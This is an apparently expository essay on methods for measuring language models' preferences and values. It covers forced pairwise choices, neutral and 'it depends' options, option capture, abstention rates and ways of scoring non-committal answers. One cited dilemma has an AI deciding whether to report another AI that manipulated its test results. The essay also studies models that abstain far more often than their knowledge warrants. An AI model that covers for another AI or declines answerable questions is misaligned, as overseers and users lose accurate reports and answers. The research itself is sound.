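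Many models kept their lean anyway. DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B had a gap of 63 points on StereoSet with and without the instruction, and its gap on the abusive messages fell only from 98 to 97. But on StereoSet, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-35B went from gaps of 57 to 65 points to within about five points of zero. The researchers' conclusion that most models answer "anything but randomly" doesn't fit these three well, although they still had gaps of 15 to 26 points on the abusive messages. (A near-zero gap could again come from always choosing the same letter.)

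A model's failure to choose at random is weak evidence of prejudice, because models also fail when the choice doesn't matter. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and 41% of the answers were "serendipity". *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a technical report on 42 models, found preferences for particular words and positions even between two meaningless labels. Before interpreting a forced choice between two groups or policies, a researcher can test pairs of meaningless labels in the same format, in both orders, to measure how strongly the model favors one option when there is nothing to have an opinion about.

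## Allowing "equal" and "it depends" when ranking a model's values

Researchers often rank a model's values by making it choose between two things at a time, such as privacy and truthfulness, or saving a life in one country and saving one in another. They combine hundreds or thousands of these choices into a single ranking. If the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends", it would often choose neither option, and its answers might produce a different ranking or no coherent ranking at all.

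### From pairs to a ranking

The simplest method is to count wins. If a model picks truthfulness over both privacy and creativity, and privacy over creativity, then truthfulness comes first, privacy second and creativity last. Elo ratings, which come from chess, also take account of the opponent, so a win against a highly rated value counts for more. Other methods look for the scores that best reproduce all the choices. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that:

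probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%.

These scores measure how consistently the model chooses, not how much the difference matters. Anyone would take $101 over $100 every time, though the extra dollar hardly matters. With greedy decoding, the scores don't even measure consistency, because the model answers "privacy" every time whether its probability of picking privacy is 51% or 99%. Repeated random sampling would distinguish those two cases, but an even split would still be ambiguous, because the model might be indifferent, be unable to compare the two values, or alternate between two firm and opposite rankings.

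*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports signs of such alternation in forced choices from seven open-weight models. When asked which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS-20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, a cycle that no single ranking can produce. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than random variation around one ranking would explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better.

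However, I would not read those rankings as separate sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 2.4 rankings for the moral dilemmas but 4.9 for comparing the populations of American cities. City populations are facts, so confusion alone can apparently produce several rankings.

Chawla and colleagues also account for refusals and for answers described as random picks, by assuming that some share of the choices are coin tosses. If that share is 40%, a three-point lead produces a 77% majority instead of 95%. A lead of only 1.2 points with no coin tosses would also produce 77%, so we can't tell from one pair whether a preference is faint or is strong but mixed with random answers.

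### The case for forced pairs

Researchers sometimes force a choice because models' answers would otherwise not differ enough to analyze. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) began with a pilot in which models could give a selfish, a generous or a balanced answer. Every model chose "Balanced" every time, so the researchers removed that option. One of the new questions asked whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it, although a balanced answer seems more sensible than either. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, gives a more principled reason for forcing a choice. It argues that developers train models to hedge when asked for a judgment, and that forced comparisons get around this training and reveal the models' leanings.

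Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case, because they tested whether forced answers fit together. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually asked ten times and in both orders, then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome (how much the model favors it) as a bell curve with its own average and spread:

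probability of choosing x over y = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(spread of x² + spread of y²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The researchers fitted the curves on some pairs and predicted the answers to others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Arbitrary answers would be less predictable and contain more cycles. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models with religions, animals, countries and policies, and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. It also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior.

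This is good evidence that most forced answers are not random. It is weaker evidence about close pairs, because much of the accuracy can come from easy pairs, such as a pet parrot versus saving a child from a terminal illness. A ranking could get nearly all the easy pairs right even if its order of neighboring outcomes were arbitrary.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found roughly this pattern when they set the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models, the broad order of outcome categories held, but the order within categories often changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

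On some close pairs, models picked the same letter in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. GPT-4o answered "A" whether a car or $3,000 came first, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

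The better predictions show that these pairs are close, but not that the model rates the two outcomes as equal, because a habit of picking "A" could also outweigh a small preference. Testing more amounts would help. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $4,000 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, "equal" would be the wrong description. Either the letter habit would be hiding a preference, or the model would have no precise rate of exchange between cars and money, in which case "it depends" would be more accurate. The published example has only the three amounts, so it can't show which description is right.

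### One life against another

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers inferred this exchange rate rather than asking the model for it directly. They fitted a curve for each country, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another.

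With a logarithmic curve, a small gap in utility can become a large ratio. Suppose that utility is 0.2 × ln(number of lives) plus a constant for each country, and that every outcome has a spread of 1. A ten-to-one exchange rate then needs a gap of only 0.46. When one life is set against one life, that gap means choosing the favored country 63% of the time. (The 0.2 and the spread are invented, so this shows what is possible and not what happened with GPT-4o.)

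Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the inequality would remain if the model could give a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They used every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and with three repeats, at the same temperature as the original experiment. One version had a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had a four-point scale without it. They averaged the ratings for each country on a scale from 0 to 1.

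On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for 100% of the pairs, so every country scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values may result from the format and that GPT-4o consistently values lives equally when the scale includes a neutral option.

The result is evidence against using the exchange rate to describe how GPT-4o would usually answer, but it doesn't show that the forced ratings were meaningless. Each country appeared in both positions, so a habit of favoring Option A would have cancelled out. The uneven scores must therefore have come from random variation or something about the countries. GPT-4o could slightly favor some countries but never express this when "No preference" is available.

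The experiment also lacks pairs with an obvious answer, such as saving one person or saving ten. If GPT-4o had answered "No preference" there too, its perfect neutrality would be option capture, not evidence that it values the lives equally. Dickerson and colleagues found that models hardly ever chose to flip a coin when deciding who should get a kidney, so models don't take every neutral option, but that doesn't show what GPT-4o would do on this scale. The two experiments also measured different things, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against one life and didn't calculate an exchange rate.

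People have shown much the same reversal. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of participants chose whom a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save everyone. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simpler versions of its questions to American and British samples. When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose women, but when another group could also answer that the car should treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

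Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, pointed out in a published reply that the two unequal answers contained the word "kill" and the equal one did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering description of equal treatment in a second study. The share of people choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still chose it on gender. Norbert Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand equal treatment in different ways, and proposed asking about impartiality instead.

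The reply also reports on 585,531 Moral Machine users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equality at the midpoint. Users kept the strong preferences from the forced choices, including those for saving more lives and younger people. On the weak ones, including the preference for women, they mostly chose equality. The only exception was social status, where users had favored high-status people in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. The sliders started from an estimate of each user's own preferences, which may have influenced the results, but the pattern was the same among users who had moved the slider in question.

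So an "equal" option seems to remove people's weak preferences but not their strong ones. *Mind the Gap* makes a similar claim about language models.

### Sixteen values in three combinations

The test in *Mind the Gap* comes from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and ranked them in two ways. For the *stated* ranking, a model chose between two named values when asked questions such as "Which is more important to uphold?" For the *revealed* ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients.

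Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each action with the values that supported it, and those values gained Elo points whenever the model being tested chose the action. The term "revealed" is somewhat too strong, since the model names an action but doesn't carry it out.

Chiu and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

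correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of values. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two random rankings of 16 values have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases, so these correlations show a lack of agreement, not a reversal. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

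*Mind the Gap* tested whether forced choices had caused the mismatch by giving 24 models two more answers, "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". The study used greedy decoding, had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies, and dropped the neutral ones before ranking the values. It also excluded from the comparison any model that was neutral more than 99% of the time.

| Questions about named values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
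|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the typical difference (root mean square) between a value's two ranks fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models tended to show better agreement in the middle combination, with a correlation of 0.58, but not in the other two.

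On the questions about named values, models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "it depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly took a side. But Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time, and the 8B versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.

### Firm priorities or different comparisons

The researchers argue that a model gives neutral answers when its preference is weak, so dropping those answers leaves its firm priorities, which match its choices in the dilemmas. That would fit the Moral Machine slider results. But dropping answers also changes which other values each value is compared with.

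The stated ranking orders values by the share of committed answers each one wins. Suppose a model takes a side on privacy only when comparing it with creativity, adaptability and learning, and picks privacy each time, so privacy's share is 100%. Truthfulness wins nine of its ten decided pairs, some of them against much stronger values, and loses only to protection. Privacy then ranks above truthfulness, even though the model answered "it depends" when asked to choose between them.

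A correlation of 0.7 also requires less agreement than it seems to. Chiu and colleagues found that creativity, adaptability and learning consistently ranked among the leading models' lowest values in the dilemmas. A stated ranking that put those three at the bottom and shuffled the other 13 at random would have an expected correlation of about 0.46. If it also got the top three right as a group, the figure would be about 0.75, with the middle ten still in random order. So the neutral options may have identified a few obvious priorities without reliably ordering the rest.

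The wording of the questions also changed. The forced baseline followed Chiu and colleagues, who asked, among other things, which value was "more important" and which the model acted in favor of. The new questions asked which value should take priority when the two conflict. Since every dilemma is such a conflict, this wording alone could have brought the rankings closer together.

A fairer test would present the new questions both with and without the neutral options. The researcher would find the pairs where the model chose one value over the other despite having neutral options, then rank the values using only its forced answers to those pairs. If agreement rose to 0.7, the choice of pairs would explain the improvement. Dropping the same number of pairs at random would show whether it matters which pairs are dropped.

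The collapse in the third combination is hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that is neutral on just under 99% of the dilemmas stays in the comparison, but its ranking of 16 values depends on little more than 30 choices. So few choices produce a very noisy ranking, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero even if the model's priorities haven't changed. The dilemmas where the model does pick a side may also be unusual, with one action that is plainly unacceptable whatever values it serves.

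*Mind the Gap* interprets the neutral answers as a sign that many models' preferences are weak, indeterminate or dependent on context, which are very different things. The question "Privacy or truthfulness?" gives no context, and a thoughtful person might well refuse to rank them. Chiu and colleagues' results suggest that "it depends" would often be accurate. Averaged over ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when the dilemma affected people than when it affected other AI systems, and justice ranked 6.9 places higher. A model with priorities like these could follow a firm rule in every case and still have no general answer. The neutral option also combined "it depends" with "cannot decide", so the replies don't show whether a model has a conditional view or no view.

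A model can also commit to an answer without having a firm preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial information about someone else's preferences and asked questions that the information did not settle. Models often answered anyway, although they were almost always right when the information was sufficient. Some models were told how a person ranked single items and then asked to compare two bundles. They sometimes just picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even though they had not been given that rule. The same could happen when models are asked about their own values, where there is no answer key to check against.

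*Mind the Gap* also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. For many models, including the Claude family, agreement between the two rankings got worse. This result doesn't support the idea that the stated rankings capture the rules models use to decide, but it doesn't prove the rankings wrong either, since models may handle a list of 16 priorities badly.

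### When most pairs are undecided

A complete ranking of 16 values orders 120 pairs. If a model chooses one value over the other in only 12 of those pairs, the values fall into at least four groups with no chain of choices connecting one group to another. Any order between the groups comes from the scoring method. Even within a group, the ranking can order two values that the model did not. If the model picks truthfulness over privacy and privacy over creativity but answers "it depends" for truthfulness and creativity, the ranking will still put truthfulness above creativity.

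An "equal" answer can support ranking two values as tied, but an "it depends" answer can't. A model that answers "it depends" might favor truthfulness in a courtroom and creativity in a novel, so a tie would be wrong in both settings.

When a model gives few committed answers, the safest result to report is a list of the pairs it decided, with the number of times it took a side on each. Grouping the values into a few broad tiers may also be justified if the decided pairs connect the tiers and the answers stay the same when the questions are reworded. *Mind the Gap* asked about each pair ten times, using five wordings and both orders. If a model took a side in three of those ten and favored truthfulness over creativity each time, a researcher can report that. The three answers can't show that truthfulness is the model's third most important value, or that it matters twice as much as creativity.

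## Finding out why a model takes a non-committal option

A model that answers "don't know" or "it depends" may do so for at least four reasons:

- It has no lean, so its answers favor neither side however the researcher words or orders the question.
- Its developer has trained it not to voice views on such topics, whether or not its answers would otherwise lean.
- It takes a non-committal option whenever one is listed, which is option capture.
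- Its probabilities are spread over several answers, and this particular draw happened to be non-committal.

Asking models why they chose a non-committal option works badly, even though it is the simplest method and the one Sturgis and colleagues used with people who chose a midpoint. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three small commercial models why they had answered "Unknown" to true-or-false problems. The models could say either that they were unable to solve the problem or that it had no answer. They said it had no answer in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every problem had one. Researchers therefore have to work out the cause from the pattern of answers.

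### Rules against voicing opinions

Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that, by default, Claude should give balanced information on political topics and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. A survey question does solicit an opinion, so this wording doesn't strictly cover it. But Anthropic also asks Claude to "adopt norms of professional reticence" about its personal opinions, a phrase quoted by the blogger Szczesny. Anthropic says the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behavior, but warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to it.

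OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that one section is headed "Assume an objective point of view". According to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, one aim of the company's tests for political bias is to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it had political opinions of its own.

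Such rules weaken the comparison with people who have no opinion. According to the research summarized in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when people answer without having an opinion, their answers don't predict their behavior, fit with their related attitudes or stay the same over time. These findings may not apply to a model that follows a rule. It may decline most often on famous controversies, where its training text contains the most arguments, while people most often lack opinions on obscure topics. If the researcher removes the non-committal option, the model's answers could be steady and one-sided. People who hide an unpopular view are a closer parallel, though the rule applies to popular views as well. A model with no lean could also follow the rule, so declining is not evidence of a hidden lean either.

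The published rules suggest which non-committal option a model should choose. Anthropic allows Claude to keep an opinion to itself, but treats "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. If Claude leaned one way and followed both rules, it should choose "prefer not to answer", because "don't know" or a midpoint would misreport its position. An experiment can't test this if it offers only one of these options.

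Businesses that build products on Claude can also change some of its defaults, such as turning off balanced perspectives for a service that helps people practice debating. A researcher could repeat a survey with a system prompt that allows the model to state opinions. If the commitment rate rose sharply on politics and stayed the same on other subjects, a trained rule would be the likely reason for the non-committal answers in the original survey. A prompt that asks the model to argue for a side wouldn't suit this test, because Anthropic doesn't count persuasive essays or role-play as statements of Claude's own views.

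Role-play experiments can show only a limited amount about why a model takes a non-committal option. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models were non-committal on many political topics, but all of them supported free speech and disapproved of teaching gender theory to elementary school students. Grok and a Qwen model took sides from the first stage of the role-play, while others did so more gradually. The gradual shift could mean that a rule against taking sides weakens as the model settles into a character. It could also mean that the model is playing a character who has to make a decision, whatever the model's own answers would be.

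Models from the same developer can refuse in response to different prompts. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) asked for opinions on a 2007 American energy law. Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave it no particular motivation. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt brought in party identification. Which model appeared more reluctant would therefore depend on which of these prompts a researcher used.

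### Taking an option because it is listed

Option capture is easiest to detect on questions with a right answer. Ling and colleagues gave their three models 1,000 logic problems whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" to the answer options, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Cerulean" or "Triangular", changed the selection rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

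That remark suggests that the models weren't choosing the extra option blindly. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was correct. When the researchers removed the option from the problems the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. Guessing alone would get 50%, and a model that could solve 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest would get 66% (0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2). By this estimate, the models could have solved only about a third of the problems they declined, although Ling and colleagues attribute the models' choice to bias rather than inability.

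The number of other answers on the list had a large effect. On four-option exam questions, the same models chose an added "Unknown" only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time. The rate was this low even on a set of logic questions where GPT-5.4-nano got only half right, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap between these questions and the true-or-false problems. An "agree or disagree" question with "don't know" added looks more like the true-or-false problems, so two-sided opinion questions are a particular concern.

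*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) shows that training can produce option capture. The study used small models (135 million to 3.8 billion parameters) and the bias test BBQ, where "unknown" is the correct answer to questions that give too little information. Rath mixed examples of such answers into the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, then gave the resulting models 2,376 science questions. Each question had a right answer among its four original options, so an added fifth option, "Cannot be determined", was always wrong.

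| Version of SmolLM2-1.7B | Right without the extra option | Right with it | Took the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Further training, no added refusals | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| 1% refusal examples | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 2% refusal examples | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| 5% refusal examples | 76% | 15% | 84.8% |
| 7% refusal examples | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |
| 5% examples in matched pairs | 75% | 55% | 36.4% |

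The model trained on 7% refusal examples still knew the science. It got 75% of the questions right when it had to choose among the four real answers, and 4% when it could also choose "Cannot be determined". In the matched pairs, each question with too little information came with a version that could be answered, to teach the model the difference. This reduced capture on the science questions but didn't prevent it. (Another paired version, trained partly on a larger model's answers, took the option 98.6% of the time, but it had also lost much of its ability to answer without it.)

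On BBQ's questions with too little information, all these models scored almost perfectly because they nearly always chose "unknown". They failed on the questions that did contain the answer, where they named a person at most 13% of the time. A survey made up only of contested political questions would likewise not show whether a model chooses the non-committal option regardless of the question.

The form of the training examples seems to affect how often a model takes the extra option. When Rath presented 5% of the data in a mixture of formats, with some refusals written out in words and some options shuffled, the model took the extra option on no more than about 7% of questions in three other tests. Training it to prefer the "unknown" letter over other answers raised that figure to 86.5% on one test. A developer that trains a model to decline certain questions could therefore cause option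 capture by accident, in which case the same training would produce both the rule and the capture.

Capture can also disappear when the model isn't given a list of options. In free text, Rath's models trained on larger models' answers refused at most 5.5% of the time. They were no more likely to give a stereotyped free-text answer to questions on which they had stopped choosing "unknown" than to other questions, so the multiple-choice result was a poor guide to where stereotypes would appear in ordinary writing. The percentages shouldn't be applied to political stances, because Rath's models are much smaller than the chatbots most people use and the questions measure bias, not opinions. The test with questions that have a clear answer does still apply.

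### Measuring the churn floor

To measure the churn floor, the change to expect between two runs of the same model, Rath ran each model five times on 12,148 BBQ questions, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.3, changing only the seed that controls the random draws. For each pair of runs, the calculation was:

churn floor = refusals that became stereotyped answers in the other run ÷ all refusals in the first run

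A "refusal" here is a choice of the "unknown" option.

| Original model | Chose "unknown" | Churn floor |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 10.1% or 14.5%, depending on the hardware setup |

Resampling alone therefore turned 10% to 27% of the refusals into stereotyped answers in two models and hardly any in the other two. The two models with the higher rates seldom refused, and their refusals often appeared in only one of the five runs.

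Comparing a result with the floor can reverse its interpretation. After Rath trained Gemma-2-2B on a larger model's answers, 6.2% of its original refusals became stereotyped answers. In one run of the same procedure on SmolLM2-1.7B, 12.0% did. Only Gemma's result shows a real loss of refusals, because 6.2% is about 20 times its floor, while SmolLM2's 12.0% is below its floor of 14.5%.

For an opinion survey, the same calculation would count non-committal answers that become committed ones. Suppose a model says "don't know" to 200 of 500 questions, and in a second run takes a side on 30 of those 200. The floor is then 15%. If the model takes a side on 36 of the 200 when "don't know" is moved to the end of the list, the change is 18%, which is three points above the floor. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance.

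A figure below the floor can also mislead. After training on the larger Gemma model, one version of SmolLM2 turned only 1.2% of the original refusals into stereotyped answers, against a floor of 10.1%. This was because it now chose "unknown" on 59% of questions instead of 5%, and so gave fewer stereotyped answers overall, not because it had become better at keeping its refusals. Rath corrects for this by dividing the share of refusals that became stereotyped answers by the model's overall rate of stereotyped answers. A result of 1 means that the model was as likely to give a stereotyped answer where it had once refused as anywhere else.

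Totals can also stay the same while individual answers change. Rath tested this by moving refusals to different questions in SmolLM2's records, at a 5% rate, while keeping the number of each kind of answer fixed. Two scores based on totals detected the change in 10% and 13% of trials, while two question-by-question comparisons detected it in 95% and 99%. A researcher who compares only the overall share of "don't know" answers could miss nearly all of these changes.

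Some apparent answers come from the scoring software. A common fallback rule records the first A, B or C anywhere in a reply, so it scores "Answer unclear" as A. Rath found that for the worst-affected models this rule would have supplied up to 91% of the recorded answers, almost all of them A. Rerunning the model won't expose the error, since the rule repeats it every time. The researcher has to read a sample of raw replies, especially from any model that seems to choose the first option unusually often.

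### Readiness to abstain in newer models

Larger and more recent models also differ widely in how often they choose a non-committal option. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight of them on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four scientific answers and "I abstain from answering", in random order. One version of the test included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and is approximate.

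| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
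| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

The lowest and highest abstention rates, 0% and 63%, belong to models from the same developer. Astra's 63% does not look like option capture, because Astra seems to have answered mostly when it had good reason to. It got 92% of its answers right, compared with 52% to 69% for the other models, which would be surprising if it had abstained without regard to what it knew. Sonnet 5's abstentions are harder to defend, because it abstained on nearly half of the questions, yet its answers were right about as often as those of the Gemini models, which abstained on 6%.

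Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The questions were hard and no expert checked them, so some abstentions may have been sensible even when the "right" answer was listed. Still, differences in how readily models abstain matter for opinion surveys, because answering "don't know" to half the questions would be very unusual for Terra but might reflect little more than a general readiness to abstain in Sonnet 5.

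### Five checks and what their results show

Five checks, done in order, can narrow down the four causes, though no single test separates them all. The table gives the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

| Check | No lean | Trained rule | Option capture | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a clear answer | Answers them | Answers them | Takes the option | Mostly answers them |
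| Invented issues | Reports no opinion or no information | Reports no information, but declines real controversies | Takes the option | Varies between runs |
| Rotated positions | No change | No change | No change, unless the habit depends on position | Changes as much as in a repeat run |
| Reworded options | Prefers "no opinion" or a midpoint | Prefers "prefer not to answer" | Takes whatever extra option is listed | Changes as much as in a repeat run |
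| Repeated runs | Steady | Steady | Steady | Changes |

Questions with a clear answer come first because the other results are hard to interpret if a model fails them. The format should match the survey. If the survey offers "agree", "disagree" and "don't know", a suitable item is "Australia is larger than Belgium", with the same three answers. A four-option quiz could miss the problem, since Ling and colleagues' models rarely chose "Unknown" in that format. It helps to include plain facts about politics, such as the number of seats in the US Senate. A model that answers the geography question but declines the Senate one is probably reacting to the subject, which suggests an overbroad rule rather than capture.

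The model also has to know the answers. The untouched SmolLM2-360M chose "Cannot be determined" on 93% of the questions in a harder science test, but its accuracy fell by only 23 points because it knew few of the answers to begin with. It can't have got more than 7% right with the option available, so it got at most about 30% right without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. "Cannot be determined" is a fairly reasonable reply from a model that knows so little, so the 93% rate doesn't by itself show extreme capture. Researchers should therefore use only questions that the model reliably gets right when the option isn't listed.

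If a model takes the option on 2% of such questions and on 60% of the opinion questions, capture probably explains little of the 60%. If it takes the option on 40% of such questions, its neutrality on opinions means very little. Subtracting 40 from 60 wouldn't correct for capture, because Ling and colleagues found that abstention rises with difficulty, and nobody knows how hard an opinion question is for a model in this sense.

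The next step is to ask the model about invented issues, such as the fictional laws that pollsters have used on people. The model can't have a view on the details of a law that doesn't exist, so it should report that it lacks information. If it does so but chooses "prefer not to answer" on abortion, it is using the two options for different purposes, and a trained rule better explains its answer on abortion. If it chooses "prefer not to answer" on the fictional law too, the rule may apply to anything that sounds political. If it takes a side, its committed answers on real but obscure laws may also be responses to the name alone.

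Rotating the positions of the options shows whether position affects the result, as it did for 7.8% of items in the Korean model described earlier. That model ran at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* also reports that the model missed a pass mark of 93%, fixed in advance, under eight of ten arrangements of the options, although its abstention rate only ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%. The largest position effect Ling and colleagues found was 4.1 points. Effects of this size matter little to a claim that a model is neutral on most questions, but they can decide whether a model close to a threshold passes it.

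For the rewording check, the researcher replaces "don't know" with "no opinion", "prefer not to answer" and "it depends" in turn, then lists several of them together. A model that responds to what the options mean should divide its answers among them sensibly. A nonsense option such as "Cerulean" is a useful extreme case, but it is best listed beside a real "don't know". Otherwise, the model may pick it because it has no other way to express uncertainty.

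Repeated runs can rule out sampling noise as the cause of abstention, but they can't distinguish between the remaining causes. When Ling and colleagues reran the problems that models had answered with "Unknown", the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. The expected figure would be 8.2% if every problem had the same chance of abstention in every run, so the abstentions are far too consistent to be noise. They don't prove capture, however, because a problem that is too hard for a model in one run will also be too hard in the next.

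A model may pass the clear-answer questions, give steady answers and still decline every real controversy. Such a model may have no lean, or it may follow a rule to decline so consistently that none of the five checks can detect a lean behind it. The difference may not matter much to someone who will only use the model as it was tested, but it matters to a business that plans to change the system prompt, because a lean the rule had hidden could then appear in the product.

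## Scoring non-committal answers and reporting the result

After counting a model's answers, a researcher has to decide how to score the non-committal ones. Take the 100 answers from the paired comparison above. With "don't know" on the list, the model agreed 30 times, disagreed 10 times and said "don't know" 60 times. Without it, the model agreed 55 times and disagreed 45 times. If "agree" is worth +1 and "disagree" −1, the score depends heavily on the rule:

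| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the "don't know" answers | (30 − 10) ÷ 40 | +0.50 |
| Count them as zero | (30 − 10) ÷ 100 | +0.20 |
| Force an answer | (55 − 45) ÷ 100 | +0.10 |
| Keep them as a separate category | none | 30% agree, 10% disagree, 60% don't know |
| Report bounds | 30% to 90% would agree | −0.40 to +0.80 |

### What each rule assumes

The rules differ in what they imply about the 60 "don't know" answers. Let *s* be the share of them that would become "agree" if every answer had to take a side, and suppose that the other 40 answers stay as they are. Then:

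score = share agreeing − share disagreeing + (2*s* − 1) × share non-committal

Dropping the non-committal answers amounts to setting *s* at 75%, the share of committed answers that agree. Counting the non-committal answers as zero gives the same score as setting *s* at 50%. The forced answers imply that *s* is about 42%.

Dropping non-committal answers is reasonable if a model's reasons for declining are unrelated to which side it would take, but they are often related. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 American election, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else, so an average of its committed answers would mostly describe what it tells those users.

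Dropping refusals can also hide the difference a study is looking for. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' replies to two versions of the same request about an international conflict. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused at similar rates, 21% and 22%, but GPT-OSS refused only one version in 4% of pairs, while Qwen did so in 18%. This unequal treatment disappears from the results if the researcher keeps only pairs in which the model answered both versions. *Poli-Bias* reports its bias score with and without refusals, so readers can see the effect of dropping them.

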